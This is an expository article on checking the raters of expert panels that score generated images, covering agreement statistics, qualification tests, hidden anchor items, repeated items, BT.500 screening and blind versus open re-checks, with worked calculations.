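# Quality control for expert panels that rate generated images: qualification tests, hidden anchor items, re-checks and re-certification

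## What an image-rating panel measures and how its raters are checked

Text-to-image models generate pictures from a written description (the prompt). Developers compare these models with both automatic measures and human ratings. An image-rating panel is a group of people, called raters, who score or compare generated images against stated criteria. Some panels are open crowds recruited online. An expert panel is a selected and usually trained group that works on the same task over days or months. The panel for *ImagenWorld* (2026), for example, had 22 people, mostly graduate students, who each rated roughly 500 to 1,000 images over two months.

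The rating task can be very simple. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) showed each rater a prompt and one image, then asked how real the image looked and how well it matched the prompt, with five possible answers to each question. Three raters judged each image. The mean of their answers was the image's score, and the mean over all images was the model's score.

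Suppose a prompt asks for two dogs on a red sofa, and three raters score how well the image matches it as 5, 2 and 5. The mean is 4.0 whether the 2 came from the only rater who noticed a third dog behind a cushion or from one who clicked without looking. Panels check their raters to tell such cases apart.

### Scores, choices and small differences

A score from 1 to 5 is an absolute rating. The main alternative is the pairwise choice, in which the rater sees two images for the same prompt and picks the better one. In *Alchemist* (2025), trained professionals compared pairs on four criteria. Three of them voted on each pair, and the majority decided. Arena, a website that ranks models by anonymous public votes, turns the votes into Elo ratings, as used in chess. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the weekly rankings, Arena counts gaps within the margin of error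 as ties.

Otani and colleagues preferred absolute scores to pairwise comparisons, although they expected absolute scores to be harder to give and noisier. In a pairwise comparison, an image can win because it is good or because the other one is bad, and the models used for comparison soon go out of date.

The best direct comparison of the formats used human-made Chinese paintings, not generated images. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts judge the same paintings by choosing between them and by scoring them. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similarly several people rank a set of items, was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for scores. Each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons per expert and criterion but received only one score, which could explain part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues report that the gap remained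 when they equalised the number of judgments. However, choices alone gave no usable scale, so the team needed the scores on which experts agreed closely to define what a 2 or a 4 meant.

Either format has to resolve small differences, because competing models are often close. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for pairwise tests. If raters prefer model B with probability p, the margin is δ = p − ½. A test at the usual 5% significance level then needs about

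n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

judgments, leaving out ties, for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. A model that wins 56% of the time has a margin of 0.06 and needs about 731 judgments. In Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of image preferences, 14.2% of comparisons had margins of 0.10 or less.

If raters are careless and one judgment in five is a random click, the margin shrinks from 0.06 to 0.048 and the number of judgments needed rises to about 1,140. Collecting more judgments averages out random clicks but does not remove a bias that all the raters share.

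Absolute scores have the same problem. Otani and colleagues collected 60 ratings for each of 26 images, half real photographs and half generated by Stable Diffusion. When they drew small samples of each image's ratings, the generated images sometimes scored higher than the photographs on how well they matched the text. A stable ranking of models also needs enough prompts, but the paper is inconsistent about how many, giving more than 100 in one place and more than 500 in another.

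### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater reliability is how closely different raters agree on the same items, and intra-rater reliability is how closely one rater agrees with their own earlier ratings. Measuring intra-rater reliability requires a second round of rating. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), one labeller re-rated 100 images after a day and another 100 after three and a half days. Few papers used to report either kind of reliability. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 text-to-image papers, of which 20 used human raters and none reported how well the raters agreed.

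The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Its weakness is that people can agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each rater kept the same overall habits but handed out the answers at random. Take two raters who mark 60 images as acceptable or defective:

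| | Rater B: acceptable | Rater B: defective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: acceptable | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| Rater A: defective | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 7 | 60 |

The two raters agree on 53 of 60 images, so pₒ = 0.883. Chance agreement is pₑ = (58 × 53 + 2 × 7) / 60² = 0.858. That gives κ = 0.18, which means they agree barely more than chance would predict. This example borrows real counts from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026), in which two veterinary examiners used the state of each dog's left eye to decide whether the dog was fit for breeding.

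Both raters accept nearly every image, so they would agree 86% of the time by chance. Of the eight images that at least one rater called defective, both called only one defective. The 88% agreement rate is badly misleading if the panel is meant to find defects.

But kappa also depends on the mix of items. When Kowalska and colleagues kept the seven disagreements and split the agreed cases evenly between the two categories, kappa rose to 0.77. A real image-labelling task in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) had 89.6% raw agreement, almost the same as in the table above, but a kappa of 0.719. For this reason, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn against comparing kappa values between studies.

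Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and in its basic form a gap of one point counts as much as a gap of four. Krippendorff's alpha takes any number of raters and copes with missing ratings:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement observed within images, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were distributed randomly among the images. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) explains how the size of a disagreement between two ratings depends on the type of data. For unordered categories, it is 0 if the ratings match and 1 otherwise. For scores with equal steps, it is the squared difference, (c − k)². For ordered categories without equal steps, it depends on how many ratings in the whole data set lie between the two values.

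If every image has the same number of ratings, Dₒ for scores is just the average squared difference between two ratings of the same image, and Dₑ is the average over all pairs of ratings in the pool. Two invented sets of four images, with three raters each, show how this works out:

| Set | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Dₒ | Dₑ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed quality | 4, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 5, 5, 5 | 0.50 | 4.85 | 0.90 |
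| All good | 4, 4, 5 | 4, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

The raters differ by the same amounts in both sets, but alpha is much lower in the second because the images hardly differ. A panel's alpha can therefore fall as models improve, even if the raters don't change.

Krippendorff's convention, which Marzi and colleagues repeat, treats an alpha of 0.80 as satisfactory, 0.67 as the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions, and anything lower as poor. Agreement among image raters often falls below 0.67. Otani and colleagues got 0.41 for realism and 0.48 for caption match in their largest comparison of models on everyday captions, and *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024) treats values above 0.5 as high.

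The intraclass correlation depends explicitly on the images being rated. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For a panel, this is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from real differences between images. The consistency version ignores a constant difference between raters, while the absolute-agreement version counts it as disagreement. If one rater always scores a point below another, consistency is perfect but absolute agreement is not, so a gap between the two values suggests a systematic difference between raters.

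Readers also need to know whether a reliability figure describes one rater or the average of several. *An Evolutionary Agentic Approach for Open-ended Image Quality Perception* (2026) reports 0.859 for the mean of six raters. The Spearman–Brown formula, 0.859 / (6 − 5 × 0.859), gives about 0.50 for a single rater.

### Agreement is not accuracy

All of these statistics measure consistency, so they can't show that the ratings are right. One prompt in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* is "A bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf". Irn-Bru is a bright orange Scottish soft drink. Suppose a model draws a green bottle with an invented label, and three raters who have never heard of the drink all give it 5 for match to the prompt. Their ratings are wrong even though they agree perfectly. A fourth rater from the same background would probably not help.

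Raters can also make the same error because they rely on the same source. In *KnowVis* (2026), three raters scored each image without seeing one another's scores, but the paper discloses that the interface showed all of them the same evidence from an automatic judge. If that evidence is wrong, the raters may well agree on a wrong score.

Checking accuracy requires a standard outside the ratings. Panels use a reference score, set for an item by senior raters or by consensus, and compare everyone else's scores with it. How useful this is depends on the question. Whether an image contains garbled lettering is close to a matter of fact, and *TangPoetryBench* (2026), a test of images made from classical Chinese poems, uses a single true label per image for this instead of an average. Beauty has no true label, so a reference score for it records the senior raters' opinion, and "accuracy" means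 agreeing with them.

### Why raters disagree

A disagreement can have at least six sources, and they call for different remedies.

- Inattention. Some people hurry or give the same answer to everything. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a data set of aesthetic ratings, flagged raters who gave nearly constant scores, or who spent under ten seconds on more than a fifth of the still images. Together with a test of self-consistency, these rules removed 16 of 145 raters.
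- Missing skill. In *TangPoetryBench*, experts were right 82.7% of the time on a recognition task that called for knowledge of the poems, and crowd workers 75.0%.
- Unclear criteria. Otani and colleagues tried two wordings on 200 pairs of images and captions. With general labels, alpha was 0.18 for realism and 0.07 for match. With more specific questions and labels it was 0.39 and 0.26, which is better but still low.
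- Differing strictness. Two labellers in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* disagreed on 46 images. On 44 of them the first labeller failed the image and the second passed it. Equally strict people would have split those cases about evenly.
- Change over time. After a thousand images a rater may stop noticing extra fingers, or may start to punish them harder. Such a change in strictness or accuracy is rater drift.
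- Real differences of taste. Two careful people can disagree about whether a picture shows "a futuristic sculpture", another prompt from *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) compared AI researchers with college students on the same images. Their ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.88, but kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 depending on the criterion. Taste may explain part of that, and so may strictness.

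A single alpha value combines all six, but some of them produce different rating patterns. An inattentive rater tends to disagree with their own earlier answers, while a strict rater or one with unusual taste mostly repeats them. Strictness also pushes disagreements in one direction. Unusual taste is hard to identify because it looks just like error when ratings are compared with a reference score.

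### Four checks along the life of a panel

Before their ratings count, candidates take a qualification test in which they rate images that already have reference scores. Those who fall short do not join the panel. *SIQA* (2026), which covers scientific images, used 30 images and required a rank correlation above 0.8 with the senior raters' consensus. Qualification tests are meant to screen out candidates who lack skill or misread the criteria. Whether they also screen out candidates who score too strictly depends on the pass rule. Rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, so someone who scores every image a point too low can still pass.

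During the work, organisers check raters with hidden items. An anchor item, which crowd platforms call a gold question, is an image with a reference score that the organisers mix in unmarked. It differs from a reference image, which the rater sees openly beside the item as a guide. *TIQA* (2026) counted a user's answers in a batch only if the user got a hidden control question right. Anchor items check for inattention and, where the answer is a score, for how strict the rater is. A repeated item is an image that the same rater sees twice. It needs no reference score, so it can test attention even on questions of taste.

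In a re-check, other raters or an expert review a sample of the finished ratings. This addresses individual mistakes and can reveal unclear criteria. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), at least three further experts reviewed every annotation. *EvalMuse-40K* (2024) instead re-checked images whose scores differed by two points or more, raising the number of ratings from three to six. This takes less work, but it cannot find an image on which every rater made the same mistake. If raters still disagree, they discuss the image or a senior rater decides, a step called adjudication. *KnowVis* computed agreement on the scores from before adjudication, which is sensible because raters who have just discussed an image will agree more.

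Re-certification requires raters to pass a test again at intervals to keep working. It can detect changes in a rater's performance after the entry test, though detecting smaller changes requires more test items. Essay-scoring programmes call re-certification "calibration", a word that *SIQA* uses for its entry test. Some studies also limit workload. *Evaluating the Evaluators* allowed each expert 30 images a day, and *ImagenWorld* allowed 200 a week. These limits may slow the effects of fatigue, but they do not measure whether a rater's standards have changed.

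## What qualification tests and hidden items can detect in theory

Qualification tests and hidden anchor items each check only a small sample of a rater's work, so a good rater can fail by chance and a poor one can pass. Simple arithmetic gives the odds of each error.

### Test length and pass marks

Suppose that every answer is either right or wrong, that a candidate gets each item right with probability p, and that one answer does not affect the next. The number of right answers in n items then follows the binomial distribution. The chance of reaching a pass mark of c is

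P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = c, …, n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The table gives this chance for four tests.

| True accuracy | 10 items, pass mark 8 | 30 items, pass mark 22 | 30 items, pass mark 24 | 30 items, pass mark 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% | 97% | 82% |
| 80% | 68% | 87% | 61% | 26% |
| 70% | 38% | 43% | 16% | 3% |
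| 60% | 17% | 9% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 50% (a coin-flipper) | 5% | 0.8% | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Pass marks of 8 out of 10 and 24 out of 30 both require 80% correct answers, but the longer test separates weak from strong candidates much better. A rater whose true accuracy is 60% has a 17% chance of passing the shorter test and a less than 2% chance of passing the longer one, while a rater with 90% accuracy is slightly more likely to pass the longer one. The extra questions hardly help with raters whose true accuracy is close to the pass mark. Someone at exactly 80% has a fair chance of passing or failing either test.

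Changing the pass mark without adding items reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 26 out of 30, almost no raters with 70% accuracy pass, but 18% of those with 90% accuracy fail. Which error is worse depends on the job. Excluding a good rater means another round of recruitment, whereas a weak rater on a two-month panel may produce hundreds of poor ratings before anyone notices. This is a reason for a strict pass mark on long jobs, if there are enough candidates.

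The quality of the panel also depends on who applies. Suppose 60 good raters, who are right 90% of the time, and 40 weak ones, who are right 60% of the time, take the 10-item test. About 56 good raters and 7 weak ones will pass. If only 20 of the 100 applicants are good, about 19 good raters and 13 weak ones will pass the same test, so two fifths of the panel will be weak. With 30 items and a pass mark of 24, about 19 good raters and one weak one from this second group would pass.

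Retakes undo some of this. A 60% rater who may take three different 10-item tests has a 42% chance of passing at least one.

All these figures describe accuracy on the test items, which may differ from accuracy on the job. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) recommends that a qualification test cover the range of questions in the task. A test full of portraits reveals little about how well someone spots garbled lettering. Candidates may also concentrate harder when they know they are being tested.

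### Tests with graded scores

If raters give scores from 1 to 5, organisers can count any score within one point of the reference score as correct. The binomial arithmetic then applies, but guessing succeeds more often. If the reference scores are spread evenly over the scale, someone who picks scores at random will be correct about half the time, and someone who always answers 3 will be correct 60% of the time.

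The usual alternative is to require a minimum correlation with the reference scores, such as the 0.8 over 30 images in *SIQA*. An observed correlation also varies by luck. Fisher's approximation converts a correlation r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which is roughly normally distributed with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). With 30 images and a threshold of 0.8, a candidate whose true correlation is 0.9 passes about 97% of the time, and one at 0.7 about 11% of the time. With only 10 images the figures are 84% and 27%. (Rank correlations are slightly noisier, but this hardly changes the results.)

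A correlation threshold is also harder to meet when the test images are more alike. If a rater's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.9 points and the images' true scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, the rater's expected correlation with the true scores is 1.2/√(1.2² + 0.9²) = 0.80. If the true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.6, the same rater's expected correlation falls to 0.55. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2023), a United Nations agency, notes in BT.500-15, its recommendation on judging television pictures, that including very good and very bad examples raises the correlations and narrows the gaps between observers. A threshold from one study is therefore a poor guide for another unless their images are about equally varied.

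Scoring every image too low by the same amount does not change a candidate's correlation with the reference scores, so organisers who care about absolute scores need a second rule. They could, for example, require the candidate's average score to be within half a point of the average reference score.

### Building and using anchor items

Anchor items need reliable reference scores. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) points out that when workers make mistakes, organisers must combine several answers to get a dependable one. If single ratings have a random error of 0.9 points, the mean of nine independent ratings has an error of 0.3. For right-or-wrong items, mistakes in the answer key lower everybody's apparent accuracy. If 5% of the keys are wrong and there are two possible answers, a perfect rater scores 95% and a rater who is right 90% of the time scores 86%.

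*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) says that hidden items should have answers that are certain, and should match the rest of the work in format and distribution. These criteria are hard to meet together because the images on which everyone agrees tend to be the easy ones. Easy anchors alone will catch raters who click at random but may miss those who lack skill.

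It helps to distinguish difficult images from ambiguous ones. A sixth finger on someone in the back row of a crowd is hard to spot, but raters can agree on it once a senior rater points it out, so an image like this can test skill. An image that careful experts still score anywhere from 2 to 4 after a long look makes a bad anchor. A good set of anchors also covers the whole scale, since a rater may be accurate about bad images but far too generous with mediocre ones.

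Raters should not be able to recognise anchors, because people can follow an obvious instruction and still be careless with the real work. Liu, Cai and colleagues tested this with 90 online annotators who compared AI-written text, not images. Some got realistic anchors, and others got questions with an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. Realistic anchors separated good annotators from bad ones more clearly, with a larger gap in accuracy on the remaining questions between people who got every check right and people who missed at least one.

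Repetition can also give anchors away. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* warns that workers facing large batches with few gold questions can identify them collectively. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem with small pools of questions. If a panel has 20 anchors and shows each rater an anchor 50 times during the job, each anchor appears two or three times. Ordinary images appear once, so a familiar image is probably a check. Organisers can avoid this by making more anchors or by repeating some ordinary images too. Anchors made with last year's image generator may also be recognisable from their style alone.

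With graded scores, organisers can get two measures from the same anchors. The average signed difference from the reference scores measures strictness, and the spread of those differences measures inconsistency. Here are two invented raters:

| | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Anchor 3 | Anchor 4 | Anchor 5 | Mean difference | Standard deviation of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | | |
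| Strict rater | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.45 |
| Erratic rater | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.58 |

The strict rater's scores are still useful. Organisers can add a constant to them, or show the rater some examples and ask for more generous scores. Adding a constant won't fix the erratic rater's scores, even though their average error is zero.

Organisers respond to a missed anchor in different ways. If they discard the whole batch, as in *TIQA*, and use a single two-way control question per batch, a rater who answers correctly 90% of the time loses a tenth of their batches on average, and one who guesses at random keeps half. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe a milder scheme from a text-relevance task, with one gold question for every four questions. Workers whose accuracy fell too low were first warned to reread the instructions, and were blocked only if they did not improve. The gold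 questions were visible, meaning that workers got feedback on their answers. Feedback can teach raters the criteria, but the same anchor can't test them again because they now know the answer.

### How many anchors it takes

Suppose that a rater has been right 90% of the time and has now slipped to 70%. Organisers want an 80% chance of noticing, and they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. With p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.7, the normal approximation gives

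n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The numerator is 1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.458 = 0.879. Dividing by 0.2 and squaring gives 19.3, so the check takes about 20 anchors. If the panel mixes 5 anchors with every 100 images, a rater will rate about 400 images before seeing 20 anchors. At 70% accuracy, the rater gets about 120 of those images wrong instead of the usual 40.

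Smaller declines take far longer to detect:

| Fall in accuracy | Anchors needed | Images that pass first, at 5 anchors per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 60% | 10 | 200 |
| 90% to 70% | 20 | 400 |
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 1,380 |
| 90% to 85% | 253 | 5,060 |

At this anchor rate, a panel with the workload of *ImagenWorld* (at most about 1,000 images per rater) could not reliably detect a fall to 80% before finishing its work. Raising the rate to 20 anchors per 100 images would reduce the 400 images to 100, but raters would spend a sixth of their time on images with known scores.

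The normal approximation slightly overstates how well the check works with so few anchors. With 20 anchors, the best rule is to raise the alarm at five or more mistakes. Under the exact binomial distribution, this rule has a 4.3% risk of a false alarm and a 76% chance of detecting the fall to 70%.

The 4.3% risk of a false alarm applies to each rater in each round of checks. In a panel of 22 people who are all still right 90% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm per round is 62%. An alarm is therefore better treated as a reason to review the person's recent work than as grounds for dismissal.

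Graded anchors can detect shifts in strictness with a similar number of items. If a rater's differences from the reference scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, about 20 anchors give the same 80% chance of detecting a half-point shift. This number comes from (2.487 × 0.9 / 0.5)², where 2.487 is the sum of the two constants in the earlier formula.

Published advice on the number of anchors mostly comes from crowd work. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred, which is about what the table requires for catching moderate to large declines. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, derived a rule from a different aim. Their organisers use the anchors to estimate each rater's bias, subtract it from the rater's other scores, and want the final averages to be as accurate as possible. If each rater answers ℓ items, of which k are anchors, and every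 remaining item gets r ratings with random error variance σ², the expected squared error of an item's average is

(σ² / r)(1 + 1/k)

More anchors improve the estimate of bias, but each anchor replaces a useful rating and lowers r. The best number of anchors, k, is about √ℓ for ℓ items, which is about 10 anchors in 100 items and 32 in 1,000. If raters also differ in how erratic they are, the best number rises to about √(3ℓ), which is 17 in 100 and 55 in 1,000.

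The number of anchors doesn't have to match the formula's optimum exactly. With 100 items per rater, using 5 anchors instead of the optimal number increases the squared error by only about 3%, but using just one increases it by about two thirds.

The square-root rule applies when organisers judge raters on the anchors alone. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler found that far fewer anchors are enough if a statistical model also learns from the raters' agreement on the ordinary items. The number needed is then about ℓ divided by the square root of the total number of items, or 10 anchors for raters who each score 1,000 out of 10,000 images. This reduction depends on using the right model. When the researchers simulated biased raters and fitted a model that assumed no bias, the optimal number of anchors rose to almost half of all the items. They recommend judging raters on the anchors alone if the model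 is in doubt.

Neither version of the rule addresses how to detect a rater whose work has deteriorated. The 32 anchors it prescribes for 1,000 images are enough for one good test of a fall from 90% to 70%, and that test is complete only after the rater has rated most of the images.

### Repeated items

BT.500 suggests repeating some presentations from one session to the next to check that observers are coherent. Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, give a model that makes clear what such a check can find. They describe a score as

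U = ψ + Δ + vX

where ψ is the true quality of the item, Δ is the rater's bias, v is the size of the rater's random errors, and X is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the same person scores the same image twice, ψ and Δ are the same both times. Subtracting one score from the other leaves v(X₁ − X₂), which has a standard deviation of v√2.

Having a rater score the same images twice cannot reveal a constant bias, because the bias cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A rater who scores every image exactly one point too low gives identical scores on both occasions and looks perfect. Organisers can still estimate v, the standard deviation of the rater's random error, by dividing the standard deviation of the differences by √2. They can also detect a change in bias. If the second scores are lower on average, the rater has become stricter. Spacing the repeats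 weeks apart makes such changes easier to see and gives raters time to forget their first scores, which they might otherwise repeat from memory.

When choosing between two images, a rater who is right with probability p makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 82% for a rater who is right 90% of the time, 58% for one who is right 70% of the time and 50% for one who guesses at random. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% takes about 20 repeats, the same as with anchors, but only if all the mistakes are random slips, because a rater who has misunderstood the criteria makes the same mistake both times.

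Lazy strategies can also look consistent. Someone who gives every image a 4 never contradicts an earlier score, so organisers also need to check that scores vary. In pairwise tasks, they can swap the two images on the second showing, so that a person who always clicks on the left contradicts every earlier choice.

### Screening by agreement with the panel

Organisers can also do without special items and compare each rater with everyone else. The best-known procedure is in BT.500, which the ITU wrote for viewers in television-picture tests. It works as follows:

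1. For each item, compute the mean and standard deviation of all the observers' scores, and the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of the distribution are. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.
2. If the kurtosis is between 2 and 4, set limits at two standard deviations above and below the mean. Otherwise set them at √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations.
3. For each observer, count the scores above the upper limit (P) and below the lower limit (Q).
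4. Reject the observer if P + Q is more than 5% of his or her scores and |P − Q| / (P + Q) is less than 30%.

Suppose an observer scores 100 items and goes over the upper limit 6 times and under the lower one 4 times. Outliers make up 10% of the scores and the imbalance is 2/10, which is below 30%, so the organisers reject this observer. An observer with 8 high outliers and 2 low ones has an imbalance of 6/10 and stays. The rule is meant to reject people who are erratic in both directions and keep those who are only generous or strict. Pinson (2015), in *Subject Screening*, warns that the procedure might discard people who score consistently high or low, but the 30% condition should prevent this.

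The same condition can spare raters who should be removed. Li and colleagues examined a public Netflix data set in which a software fault had shuffled four viewers' scores. All four had more than 5% outliers, but the rule caught only three because too many of the fourth viewer's outliers happened to fall on the same side.

A bigger problem for image panels is the small number of raters per image. Among n scores, none can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from their mean, which is 1.15 for three scores and 1.79 for five. If three people rate each image, as in many of the panels described earlier, no score can cross the two-standard-deviation limit, so the procedure will never reject anyone.

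No score can reach the wider limit of 4.5 standard deviations from the mean in a group of fewer than 22 observers. BT.500 normally calls for at least 15 observers and restricts this screening to groups of fewer than about 20, so the wider limit can never flag a score when the screening is used as intended. Suppose 14 observers give an image a 5 and the fifteenth gives it a 1. The kurtosis is 13, so the wider limit applies, but the 1 is only 3.6 standard deviations below the mean and does not count as an outlier.

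BT.500 also restricts the procedure to non-expert observers and to one use per set of results. Repeating it would be risky because each round of removals shrinks the standard deviations, which pushes more people over the limits.

BT.500 also offers a simpler method based on correlation. Organisers correlate each observer's scores with the panel's mean scores, using the lower of the ordinary and rank correlations. They then discard everyone at or below a threshold, which is the lower of 0.7 (0.85 for some test formats) and the panel's average correlation minus one standard deviation. If the average is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.05, the threshold is 0.70. If carelessness across the whole panel lowers the average to 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.15, the threshold falls to 0.35 and the test becomes easier to pass.

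A fixed threshold can exclude reliable raters. Saupe (2025), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of Outlier Detection in Subjective Image Quality Assessment*, simulated image ratings with some random raters mixed in. A cut-off of 0.75, which another ITU standard recommends for video, wrongly removed many of the reliable raters.

In small groups, including a rater's own scores in the panel's mean also inflates the rater's correlation with it. If three people all score at random, each still has an expected correlation of 0.58 with the mean of the three. *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026), a study of images that record the direction of light as well as its brightness, avoided this by recomputing the panel's scores without the person under review. It kept people whose rank correlation with the others was at least 0.7. For pairwise choices, the researchers calculated how probable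 each person's choices were, given a quality scale estimated from everyone else's. They excluded anyone more than three standard deviations below the average. By the formula above, a rater can fall that far below the average only in a group of at least 11.

Rejecting a rater also discards their good scores. Li and colleagues instead keep every rater but give erratic ones less weight. They start with each item's mean score and estimate a rater's bias as the average difference between the rater's scores and those means. They subtract this bias from the rater's scores, and the spread of the remaining differences from the means measures the rater's inconsistency, v. They then recompute the item means with weights of 1/v² and repeat until the scores converge. A rater with v = 1.5 gets a ninth of the weight of one with v = 0.5. BT.500 now includes this method for difficult conditions such as crowdsourcing.

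None of these methods can detect an error that the whole panel shares. In the model of Li and colleagues, adding a point to every rater's bias and subtracting a point from every image's true quality leaves the scores unchanged, so they assume that the biases average zero. In a study by Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household goods and all tended to guess too low, which only a comparison with the true prices revealed. Finding such errors is the main reason to use anchors on a panel that already has several raters per image.

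Pinson calls the thresholds in automatic screening "essentially educated guesses" and reports that many psychologists object to removing anyone who understood the task. Her compromise is to analyse the data with and without the excluded raters and report any conclusion that changes.

### What better raters are worth

Tests and anchors take time that the panel could spend on collecting more ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula puts the two on the same scale. If a single rater's scores have reliability ρ₁, the average of n raters has reliability

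ρₙ = nρ₁ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ₁)

Rearranging it shows how many times more raters a panel would need to get the same benefit as raising single-rater reliability from ρ₁ to ρ₁′:

m = ρ₁′(1 − ρ₁) / (ρ₁(1 − ρ₁′))

Suppose a qualification test raises single-rater reliability from 0.4 to 0.5. Then m = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.5) = 1.5, so two tested raters are as good as three untested ones. Both groups have a reliability of 0.67. Using the two tested raters saves one rating per image, or 10,000 ratings for 10,000 images, and the test is worth having if it costs less than those ratings. If the test raises reliability to 0.6 instead, m = 2.25, and four tested raters would match nine untested ones.

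The formula assumes that raters are equally reliable and that their errors are independent. *A standard for test reliability in group research* stresses that any added raters must be similar to the existing ones. If two trained students judge how aggressive some children are, researchers can train a third. If the raters are the children's parents, researchers have no similar raters left to add, so the calculation is pointless. Much the same problem arises with a panel whose senior raters are the only people who know classical Chinese poetry.

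The formula can work well among similar raters. *Better Together* tested a scoring guide for intelligence reports and found an average reliability of 0.498 for two raters, 0.608 for three and 0.897 for fifteen. Given the two-rater figure, the formula predicts 0.60 for three and 0.88 for fifteen. The smaller groups were all subsets of the same raters, so this does not test how well the formula predicts reliability when a panel adds new people.

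Errors that raters share violate the assumption of independence and inflate the reliability that the formula predicts. A qualification test can have the same effect if it selects people who share the senior raters' taste. Single-rater reliability will rise, which has the same effect in the formula as adding raters, but the panel may be no better at predicting what anyone else thinks of the images.

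## What re-checks and repeated certification can detect in theory

Re-checks and re-certification, like entry tests and hidden items, rely on samples, so they can miss problems by chance. Re-checks also have their own biases, because inspectors lean towards a score they can see, and images picked for very high or low scores tend to score closer to the average the next time.

### Blind, open and disputes-only re-checks

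In a blind second rating, another rater scores the image without seeing the first score. Comparing the scores shows how far the raters differ, but not which of them is wrong. If two equally good raters each have a random error of 0.9 points, their scores will be more than two points apart about 12% of the time. A large gap is therefore a reason to look at the image again, but it does not prove that the first rater made a mistake.

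Letting either person flag a fault also produces more false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 breast X-rays, a blinded second reader called back another 612 women for tests, and those tests found 82 more cancers.

In an open inspection, a senior rater sees the score and decides whether it can stand. Inspectors can work out why something went wrong, for example that several raters ignored garbled shop signs because the instructions never mentioned background text. But they find fewer mistakes than they would if they couldn't see the score. *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), by England's exam regulator Ofqual, describes a 1979 experiment by Murphy in which two senior examiners re-marked 100 scripts that showed the original marks and comments and 100 that did not. The new marks correlated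 with the old ones at 0.94 when the examiners could see the old marks and at 0.87 when they could not. The average gap between old and new marks was 2.74 when the old marks were visible and 5.51 when they were hidden, as would happen if seeing the old marks moved the examiners halfway toward them.

Breast screening shows the same pull towards an earlier, visible decision on a much larger scale. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the screening of 1.12 million women in England, each by two readers. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. Disagreements went to arbitration, so a second reader who went along with the first kept doubtful cases away from the arbitrators. Part of the difference may come from the screening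 centres, since first readers, who had no earlier decision to influence them, also recalled slightly fewer women where the second reader was blinded.

Open review can still be a good way to correct scores. Ofqual had 32 examiners try several review procedures on the same scripts, then compared the results with an estimated true mark, the average of many blind marks. Of the original marks, 74% were within two marks of this estimate. Two blind re-marks followed by discussion did best, with 86%, and open review came second. A single blind re-mark did worse than open review, even though using blind marks to estimate the true mark should have favoured it. A blind re-mark replaces one person's errors with another's, while an open reviewer can use the first examiner's reasoning. Image panels could also average the original score with the blind one, which Ofqual did not test.

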